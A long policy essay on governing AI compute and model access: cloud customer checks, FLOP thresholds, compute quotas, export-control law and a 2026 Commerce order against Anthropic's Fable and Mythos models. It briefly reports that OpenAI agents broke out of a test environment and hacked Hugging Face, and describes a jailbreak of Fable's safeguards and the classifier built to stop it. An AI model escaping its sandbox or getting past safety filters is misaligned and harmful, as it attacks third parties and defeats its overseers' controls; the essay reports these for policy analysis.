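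The banking precedent also shows that a reporting duty achieves little if nobody enforces it. According to Egan and Heim, regulators made little effort to enforce American bank reporting from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Banking compliance cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, but the cost of checking customers is less worrying for computing because hardly anyone spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

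Very large training runs are harder to oversee when a company uses its own data centre, because no cloud provider is there to identify it. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, so that a company could not avoid them by calling its use internal. That would close the legal gap, but the company would be checking itself and would have an interest in the result. An independent cloud provider is a more reliable source, and to replace one the government would need inspectors or auditors with access to the company's records.

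### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The US government moved towards adopting the idea on 29 January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report the use of their services for large AI training (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The proposal would have let the Secretary of Commerce exempt some providers and impose conditions or bans on customers from particular countries.

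The proposal combined two older projects, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*. Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, and BIS records that the Commerce Department sought comments on implementing it that September. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, added the reports on training. It initially set the threshold at 10^26 operations and dealt with models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

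Because of this history, the proposal was in one respect much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme, which called for checks only on customers near a very high threshold. The department wanted each provider to keep a written, risk-based Customer Identification Program, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes, and the identity checks applied to foreign customers generally. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the proposal's definition of IaaS included content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution. These are routine parts of the internet with little connection to training AI. Most of the work would have fallen on providers with thousands of small foreign customers, even if they never hosted a large training run.

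The proposal was also narrower because it left out domestic customers. The AI order required American developers to report on their own large models, but it did not require their cloud providers to confirm the reports. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record and validate domestic customers at the same threshold, so that the government could compare the providers' records with the developers' reports.

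Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Biden left office without a final rule. President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the older order on hackers in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. BIS's November 2026 rule now requires some customer checks, but their purpose is to find companies from embargoed countries.

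States have had more success requiring reporting on large models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California designed its law, SB 53, to collect evidence before writing stricter rules, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. These laws place duties on developers rather than on the companies that rent them chips.

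A government can regulate the right companies and still learn nothing from them if it requires them to report too little. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

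### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. California also uses a 10^26 threshold.

The higher figure, 10^26 operations, no longer identifies the leading models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to developers learning to get more from each operation. Three years earlier, Heim and Egan had expected the threshold to capture the next generation of large models.

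If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a model with an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take 10^26/g^t FLOP after t years. The table's rates are assumptions chosen to show how quickly the requirement can fall.

| Years later | Requirement halves each year | Falls to a third each year | Falls to a sixth each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
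| 1 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the middle rate, a developer could match the original model with less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after a little over two years. After three years, it would need about 1,200 H100s for 90 days, compared with the first developer's 32,000. At $5 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from $350 million to $13 million. After four years, about 400 H100s would be enough, below even the threshold in the remote access rule.

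A fixed threshold can also become too strict. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected the computing used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, a company that used 10^25 FLOP to train its best model would pass 10^26 within 20 to 40 months. The threshold would cover more and more ordinary products from large companies, while a small group using newer methods could train something more dangerous below it.

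backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for plans to monitor large clusters under an international agreement. One such plan would let everyone share better training methods, on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to make those methods dangerous. That assumption is wrong if any cluster of that size goes unmonitored.

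Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, was less alarmed. He pointed out that Kaplan wrote about most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then could cut this by a factor of three, so matching it would still take 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but he is right to separate the strongest models from the rest, because a threshold has to catch models with dangerous abilities, not every model that sells well. Even on his figures, though, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves no margin, and any further improvement in methods would allow a training run below it to match Fable 5.0.

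### Lowering the threshold

The simplest response is to lower the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted the government to review it regularly, lowering it as training became more efficient or raising it if society became better at coping with powerful models. The EU's AI Act also lets the European Commission amend its threshold without new legislation.

Lowering the threshold brings in more companies, however. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported that he later put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the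 proposed figure, and warned of costs for smaller developers.

Sacks is probably right that the bill would reach more companies each year, but his comparison makes the threshold look lower than it is. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, they used less than ten times the 10^25 threshold, and raising it tenfold would miss some of the leading models. The burden also depends on what the law requires. Showing identity papers to a cloud provider is a small burden for a start-up with a $35 million training budget, but annual safety audits might not be.

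The threshold may not have to fall as fast as reported efficiency gains suggest. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help a great deal in large training runs but very little in small ones. In his hypothetical example, one design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of four at 10^25 FLOP. A company far below the frontier would then gain less from a published method than the company that discovered it. Regulators would need measurements at several scales to know how far to lower the threshold, but companies rarely publish them.

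### Testing the model instead

Kaplan would rather judge the finished model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

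His figures show how much can change in that later stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The models were tested under different conditions, so small gaps may mean little. Anthropic proposes combining tests of ability with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors.

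Such tests measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but a cloud provider cannot use them to decide whether to accept a customer, because the model does not exist yet. FLOP are still useful for that decision, so the government could set a fairly low FLOP threshold for identifying the customer and base any restrictions on tests during and after training. The EU already combines the two to some extent, since the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP.

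### Counting more of the computing

Another response is to add together the compute from a model's separate training runs. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining with one provider and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning with another. Neither provider sees a run of 10^26, but training the model took 1.1 × 10^26 in total. SB 53 counts later training toward the original run's total. That would not fix the 10^26 threshold, though, because according to backslashN, an Anthropic employee clarified that the company's figures already include reinforcement learning.

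A regulator could go further and count all the computing a company uses for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for restricting this total, because finding better methods requires testing many ideas, and each test needs computing. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling the computing alone would then speed up progress by about 37%. If that is roughly right, a threshold for single runs would not cover the small experiments that gradually make it less effective.

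In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how the count might work. A company would log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload, then publish how much went to improving its models and how much to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share for improving its models from 66% to 20%. Such a limit resembles a compute quota, but it applies to one kind of work, not the company's total use.

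Companies would have good reason to label research as something else. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, though they think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6% of a company's computing. For a company with 100,000 H100s, that would be 6,000 chips, which in 90 days could complete a training run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

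## Starting with military, intelligence and critical-infrastructure uses

A threshold based on the size of a training run misses small models with dangerous uses. A model that picks out tanks in satellite photographs needs far less computing to train than a leading chatbot, but may be more useful to an army.

Kim, writing for the Korea Economic Institute, proposes choosing where to apply access controls first by what the computing is used for. The United States and South Korea would pilot the controls in a few high-risk areas, such as training military-relevant models, AI systems in critical infrastructure, and intelligence applications that also have civilian uses. They would consider extending the controls to other allied countries only after regulators and companies had tried different logs, thresholds and methods of enforcement.

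This choice is based on what Kim calls functional weaponization, the idea that AI becomes weapon-like once it performs a military function, such as identifying targets or automating cyber operations, even if nobody builds it into a weapon. Someone who can log in to an analysis system connected to sensitive sensors could predict an opponent's military movements without receiving the model or its code. Export law has long covered drones and missiles, but it has trouble covering this kind of remote access.

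Heim and Egan proposed similar targets in 2023. They argued that controls on rented computing can be more precise than controls on chips, and wanted the United States to use that precision against China's military modernisation, domestic surveillance and intelligence work.

### The compute quota

The first of Kim's two instruments is the compute quota. Kim compares two organisations that each run 100 H100s. One runs them for two days and uses 4,800 chip-hours (100 × 24 × 2), while the other runs them for six months and uses up to 438,000. In both cases the chips have a combined TPP of about 1.6 million, roughly an eighth of the threshold in the remote access rule, so that rule treats the two organisations alike.

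Kim overstates what the longer run can achieve, though, by describing the second organisation as repeatedly training "massive models" and quickly building strategic capabilities for military use. In six months, 100 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed perform about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That is too little to train a leading model from scratch, but enough to adapt an existing one many times.

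Chip-hours are a rough measure, though they are easy to read off a bill. A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, and an idle chip does none. Kim therefore includes workload intensity in the definition, along with the number of chips and the time. The paper leaves the ceiling, the period and the unit open, and its sample rule allows "X GPU-hours per month" (the H100 is a GPU).

A monthly quota limits how much computing a customer uses, but not how fast. Suppose the quota is 73,000 chip-hours. One customer could run 100 chips all month, while another could run 1,000 chips for three days. They would do nearly the same amount of work, but the second would have its model almost four weeks earlier. A regulator worried about speed would also need to limit how many chips a customer can use at once.

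The quota is also meant to show who is accumulating computing. Kim contrasts 100 chips shared among universities in several allied countries with 100 chips that one military agency keeps for itself. If ten universities share 100 chips equally for six months, each gets about 43,800 chip-hours. They could still pool their shares in a single project, so a regulator would have to count by project as well as by organisation. At present, a company can import chips under a licence and then give one tenant far more computing than the licensing officers expected, but a quota written into the licence would make this a breach of its terms.

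Kim concedes that capability also depends on data and skilled staff. This is a problem for the pilot, because many military applications need those more than computing. Whoever trains the tank-spotting model, for example, may find labelled photographs harder to get than chips.

### One request under Zero Trust

Kim's second instrument comes from Zero Trust, a cybersecurity approach in which a computer system treats no user as trustworthy by default, checks each request for access and grants only the privileges the task needs. Kim would turn the terms of an export licence into rules that a data centre enforces automatically through attribute-based access control. The system would check facts about the user, the project and the machine against those rules, whereas a simpler system might let anyone with the job title "engineer" use everything.

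Suppose a South Korean engineer in Seoul wants to use 200 H100s in Texas for three days to train a model that detects ships in radar images. The system first confirms the engineer's identity, perhaps with a password and a security key, and looks up the nationality and employer on the account. Second, it checks whether the engineer's role allows starting training runs or only reading results. Third, it checks the project, which the employer has registered as coastguard research, and finds that the rules allow training for that purpose. Fourth, it checks whether the project may use the high-end cluster or only older chips.

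The last check is the project's monthly ceiling of 40,000 chip-hours. The project has already used 30,000 and the job needs 14,400, so the system refuses the job, records the refusal and alerts the operator. The engineer can resubmit it with a limit of 50 hours, which would use exactly the 10,000 chip-hours that remain. Approval of that job would not carry over to the next one. If a Chinese company bought the employer in the meantime, the same request could fail at the first check.

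A scheme that starts with uses still sorts people by nationality. For example, one of Kim's sample rules bars accounts of certain nationalities from training on high-end clusters. Because a rule attached to the account applies before the system assigns any machine, it avoids the difficulty that led BIS to drop its nationality condition for clouds in 2009.

Kim would also control particular functions that customers call over a network using commands such as "/train", "/fine-tune" or "/target-detection". This works well if the provider built the function and knows what it does, but poorly for infrastructure as a service, where customers install their own software. The checks also cannot establish that "coastguard research" is an honest description, which raises the wider problem of whether anyone can verify a purpose.

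### Lighter rules for allies

Kim would reserve the strictest checks for sensitive models, high-end training, defence applications and risky functions. Low-risk research between trusted institutions in allied countries would rely more on later audits. The Korea Economic Institute's summary of the paper adds separate ceilings for allied public research institutions and for commercial or state-affiliated users. Relying on audits would spare universities much of the work, but it is safe only where a mistake would do little harm, because an audit cannot retrieve a model that somebody has already downloaded.

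The case for a joint system is that one login can fall under two countries' laws. A researcher in Silicon Valley might connect to a model in Seoul to study its design or train it further. South Korean law on strategic technology covers acts such as handing over materials, training people and giving technical guidance, and Kim argues that it is unclear whether a login counts. A Korean engineer who uses American chips faces similar uncertainty under American law. Kim wants a working group to agree on common standards for logging, monitoring and identifying risky functions. The two governments would then write quotas into their export licences, with higher limits for allies.

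South Korean companies would gain from such an arrangement, and the paper appeared in a setting meant to promote such gains. Rozman (2026), in *How the U.S.-South Korea Joint Fact Sheet Lays the Future*, introduces the paper as part of a set of recommendations for carrying out what Donald Trump and President Lee Jae Myung agreed at their October 2025 summit. But Washington also has its own reasons to make controls bearable for its allies. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that an allied control system will not last unless the United States acknowledges and offsets the uneven costs.

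Seoul may still hesitate, because it has reason to be wary of a system that can cut off its engineers automatically. In August, Ha Jung-woo, who runs South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy day to day, pointed to an American export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model two months earlier and warned that such controls could return at any time. He wants the country to keep developing its own AI, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

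Kim also meant to build on the AI Diffusion Rule, which tied chip exports to logging and security requirements and limited cluster size. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, so the two governments would now have to agree on such conditions themselves.

### What the law already covers

The United States has long had controls based on military use, including a section just for microprocessors (§ 744.17 in CustomsMobile's copy of the rules). Three other sections matter more for computing: BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, and the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. The last applies to what Americans do, even if they ship nothing.

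| Section | Users and uses | Covers services? | Usual result of an application |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 744.21 | Armed forces, national police and arms makers of China and six other countries | No | Presumption of denial, stricter for Russia and Belarus |
| § 744.22 | Intelligence arms of the armed forces of China, Russia and other listed countries | No | Presumption of denial |
| § 744.6 | Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, or for the users in § 744.22 | Yes | Denial if the support would contribute materially to such weapons; presumption of denial for military intelligence |

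The controls are narrowest where limits on rented computing are most needed. An American cloud company may not knowingly serve the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, because "support" includes any service that the company knows may benefit such a user. But these three sections would not stop it from renting servers in Virginia to a Chinese tank designer, though sanctions or the State Department's arms rules might.

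BIS could fill much of this gap without new legislation. In December 2022 Congress authorised it to control Americans' support for foreign "military, security, or intelligence services" generally. BIS proposed using that power in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024), but the regulation in force in August 2026 still had the older, narrower scope.

The second part of *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, a 2023 paper by CSET and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, examined a ban on American providers supplying any cloud service to China's military, security and intelligence bodies. Because the ban would include services that run on ordinary chips, it would help control small military models, which a control on advanced chips alone would miss.

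Foreign providers could still escape such a control by keeping Americans out of the sale. CSET added that allied governments may disagree about which organisations are complicit in, for example, the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It also thought it nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese organisation is purely commercial, because China deliberately joins civilian and military research. Shenzhen University, which has links to the government, remotely used A100 and H100 chips that it could not have bought, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. A provider could hardly tell from the university's name whether that work was military.

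BIS came closer to controlling training in May 2025, when it warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries (BIS, 2025). Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* points out that the warning is especially relevant to operators of foreign data centres that Chinese clients might use. Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* explains that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider can require a licence if the supplier knows that a model will serve such a military-intelligence or weapons use. But a supplier will seldom know this while the model is still in training.

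### Training comes before the military use

The main difficulty with starting from uses is that a civilian model can be adapted for military use with little extra computing. Suppose a Chinese company trains a general model for office work with 10^25 FLOP, and an army unit later adapts it for cyber operations with another 10^23. The adaptation takes 1% as much computing as the original training, and 100 H100s could finish it in about a month. A control on military training would apply only to the adaptation. If the company has given the army its model, the unit can do that work on chips in China, where no foreign provider will see it.

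Kim does not define "military-relevant", and the pilot's scope depends heavily on what the term means. If it covers every model that an army could adapt, the pilot will control nearly all large-scale training. A definition limited to work that customers describe as military would mean the pilot applies mostly to customers who are honest about their purpose.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided this choice in its remote access rule by controlling large amounts of computing for almost any purpose. The two approaches differ most when the purpose is unclear. A large Chinese tenant whose work nobody can classify needs a licence under BIS's rule, but a pilot limited to known military uses would probably not cover it.

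The Senate version of RASA, S. 3519, partly avoids this problem. Its examples of risky use include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to obtain, automatically attacks many kinds of computer target, or evades human control by deception. These examples depend on what the model can do, so the control could still cover a company that trained such a model for office work. Two other examples, using tools built mainly for cyberattacks and conducting surveillance designed to undermine human rights, depend on what the customer does.

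However, the Senate text applies only if the use of the chips "has demonstrated a serious risk". A regulator that must wait for a demonstration will often act after training has finished. The House text requires only that the use "could pose" such a risk. It lists no examples, although Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave similar ones in the House debate.

Kim's defenders can reply that the first version of any automatic control will make mistakes, and that a pilot limits their number. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 honest customers and its checks wrongly block 1% of them. Checking everyone would turn away 1,000 honest customers. A pilot with 500 customers would turn away five, and staff could review each case. This is a good reason to test real-time enforcement on a small group, but not to leave large training runs alone in the meantime, because a provider can identify the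 few customers behind those runs without an automatic system.

The proposed areas also need different tools. With a power grid, the worry is that an intruder takes over the AI system or that the system fails, and the operator's total computing hardly matters. Zero Trust could keep intruders out, but a quota that cut off the operator during a storm could cause a blackout. For intelligence applications, controlling the data may work better than controlling the chips, since the same image-analysis software can monitor crops or count troops.

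Most users in a pilot between the United States and South Korea would also be allied agencies, contractors and utilities, which have little reason to lie about their work. The pilot could show how often the checks block honest users, but not how well they catch dishonest ones. To find that out, regulators could have testers open accounts under false project descriptions and try to train a forbidden model. Kim sets no standard that a pilot must meet before governments extend it. Governments could base one on the share of testers who get through and the share of honest jobs the system blocks.

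## Starting with access to the most capable models

A hacking group that wants AI to find flaws in a bank's software can open an account with an AI company and pay for what it uses instead of training its own model. People who would start by controlling access to the most capable models argue that the finished model matters more than the chips, because anyone who can use it gets its abilities at once, without a data centre or a team of engineers.

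Rules that apply only to large amounts of computing would not cover a customer who bought 400 million tokens a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. That customer would occupy only about ten H100s, far below the threshold in the remote access rule and any threshold for training runs. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the tokens would cost $10,000 a day, whereas a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $350 million.

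A customer can also train one model on another's answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes Anthropic's frequent warnings that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities this way. Controlling access would therefore limit some training too.

### Copying a model or using it

A government can control copies of a model or control its use. Copying a model means copying its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the weights are valuable because a model's basic design and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than the weights are to train. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and enough chips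 can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep it permanently.

Most customers never receive the model file. They send a prompt to the developer's servers and get an answer back. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Although the developer cannot recall an answer it has sent, it can read the requests, block some of them and close the account.

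In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) adds dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack, as a narrower target for controls. He thinks model weights fit export law best because they are the actual technology. But a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers it needs to repair a faulty safeguard. It would not affect ordinary users.

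### Classification 4E091

The United States first controlled the export of model weights. In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. The entry applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations and required a licence for every destination, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

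The controls had two large exceptions. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained, companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to arms-embargoed countries. BIS also left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. BIS wanted developers to store the strongest American weights abroad only under strict security.

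The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also linked model weights to rented computing. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security told cloud providers to treat helping to train a 4E091-class model as a warning sign if the company they were training it for, or its parent, was based in certain places.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS had only begun to rescind it, and the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency. BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster confirm, though many accounts wrongly date its end to the May 2025 announcement.

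Enforcing 4E091 would have done little to stop the hacking group, which needs only an account. According to Kaplan, it also would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because they took less than 10^26 operations to train. When the Commerce Department acted against a model in June 2026, it targeted access instead of using 4E091.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity.

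Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. These letters are private notices to individual companies that they now need a licence. BIS had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but this one applied to every foreign national in the world.

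HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person inside the United States, including any Anthropic employee who was not a citizen or permanent resident. The requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it, and Anthropic risked criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply.

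Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He relied on two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, § 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for an item that might reach the military-intelligence bodies of listed countries.

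The order required a licence for every foreign person, even a Canadian accountant, although the stated concern was foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for this concern. But the firm knows of no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

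The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks said that the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws.

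Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and three less capable ones (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7) found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight of the other models tested could do this too. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and anyone with the report could repeat the test.

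Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Many users had no account of their own to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for sales platforms and coding tools that sent requests to the models in the background, since foreign employees could be using Fable without logging in to it.

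### Trusted partners, then withdrawal

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, in a second letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Quartz (2026) reported that roughly 100 companies and federal agencies were on the list. The original order still applied to Fable 5.

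In two weeks, Commerce had switched from restricting access by nationality to restricting it by employer. A Canadian engineer could now use Mythos 5, but only if their company was on the list. Oddly, the version with fewer safeguards came back first, though that is defensible if the government trusts a hundred known organisations more than it trusts a public-facing filter.

Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that he based the decision on a new evaluation of the diversion risk and on commitments from Anthropic. The company had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic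 failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. The new classifier has also increased interruptions to harmless coding work.

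Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes their view of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why a single narrow bypass justified a worldwide shutdown.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said they did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on BIS's evaluation of the risks. When asked about BIS's own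 analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

His answer on procedure covered only half of the legal basis. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick about the other half in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They pointed out that the statute on emerging technologies requires an interagency process and public notice, and asked whether Commerce had done both. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard.

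### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers throughout, so the order was lawful only if using a model counts as exporting it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of technology-transfer laws.

To treat a foreign national's use of Fable inside the United States as a deemed export, Commerce would have to show a "release" of technology or source code. Fable's users see neither its weights nor its code. As the Harvard Law Review notes, BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not reveal it and is therefore not a release.

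Commerce might answer that distillation reveals a model's abilities if a customer asks enough questions. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because BIS wrote the object code exclusion into its regulations and has written no similar exclusion for a model's answers.

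If the user is abroad, Commerce would have to show that a controlled item left the country. Mayer Brown points to the advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which BIS still posts on its website. The firm adds that Congress would have less need for RASA if BIS already had power over remote access.

The government's better argument is that some of the model's answers may count as technology under the EAR. The rules define technology to include information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and even under the 2014 opinion, a provider might export technology while a customer used its software. Working instructions for a controlled cyber tool might qualify, whatever their source, but a summary of a novel would not. But in his letter, Lutnick did not identify any answers that would qualify or any controlled items they would help someone build. Rozenshtein argues that, to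 justify a ban on all use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, a point the two sides disputed.

Anthropic might also have argued that the EAR do not cover its software because it is already widely available to the public. Harvard Law Review considers this defence plausible. But it fits poorly with the company's best argument, that customers never receive the software, because Anthropic would also have to claim that it had published the software to them.

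The Treasury has a firmer basis for restricting services, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency powers law behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and had built its platform around it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which made Legion's request largely moot.

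Under current law, the critics are probably right about ordinary use of a model. BIS would have a stronger case if it controlled weights or particular kinds of answers. It could also publish a temporary classification for models with certain technical features, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that every developer would know which models BIS meant. The classification would still leave open whether remote use is an export.

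### Adding finished software to the Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle that question through RASA by deciding whether the bill covers software as a service, which is how most people use AI models. The Senate text covers only rented machines. The House text appears to cover finished software too, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS. If the House wording became law, BIS would have clear authority to restrict access to American models.

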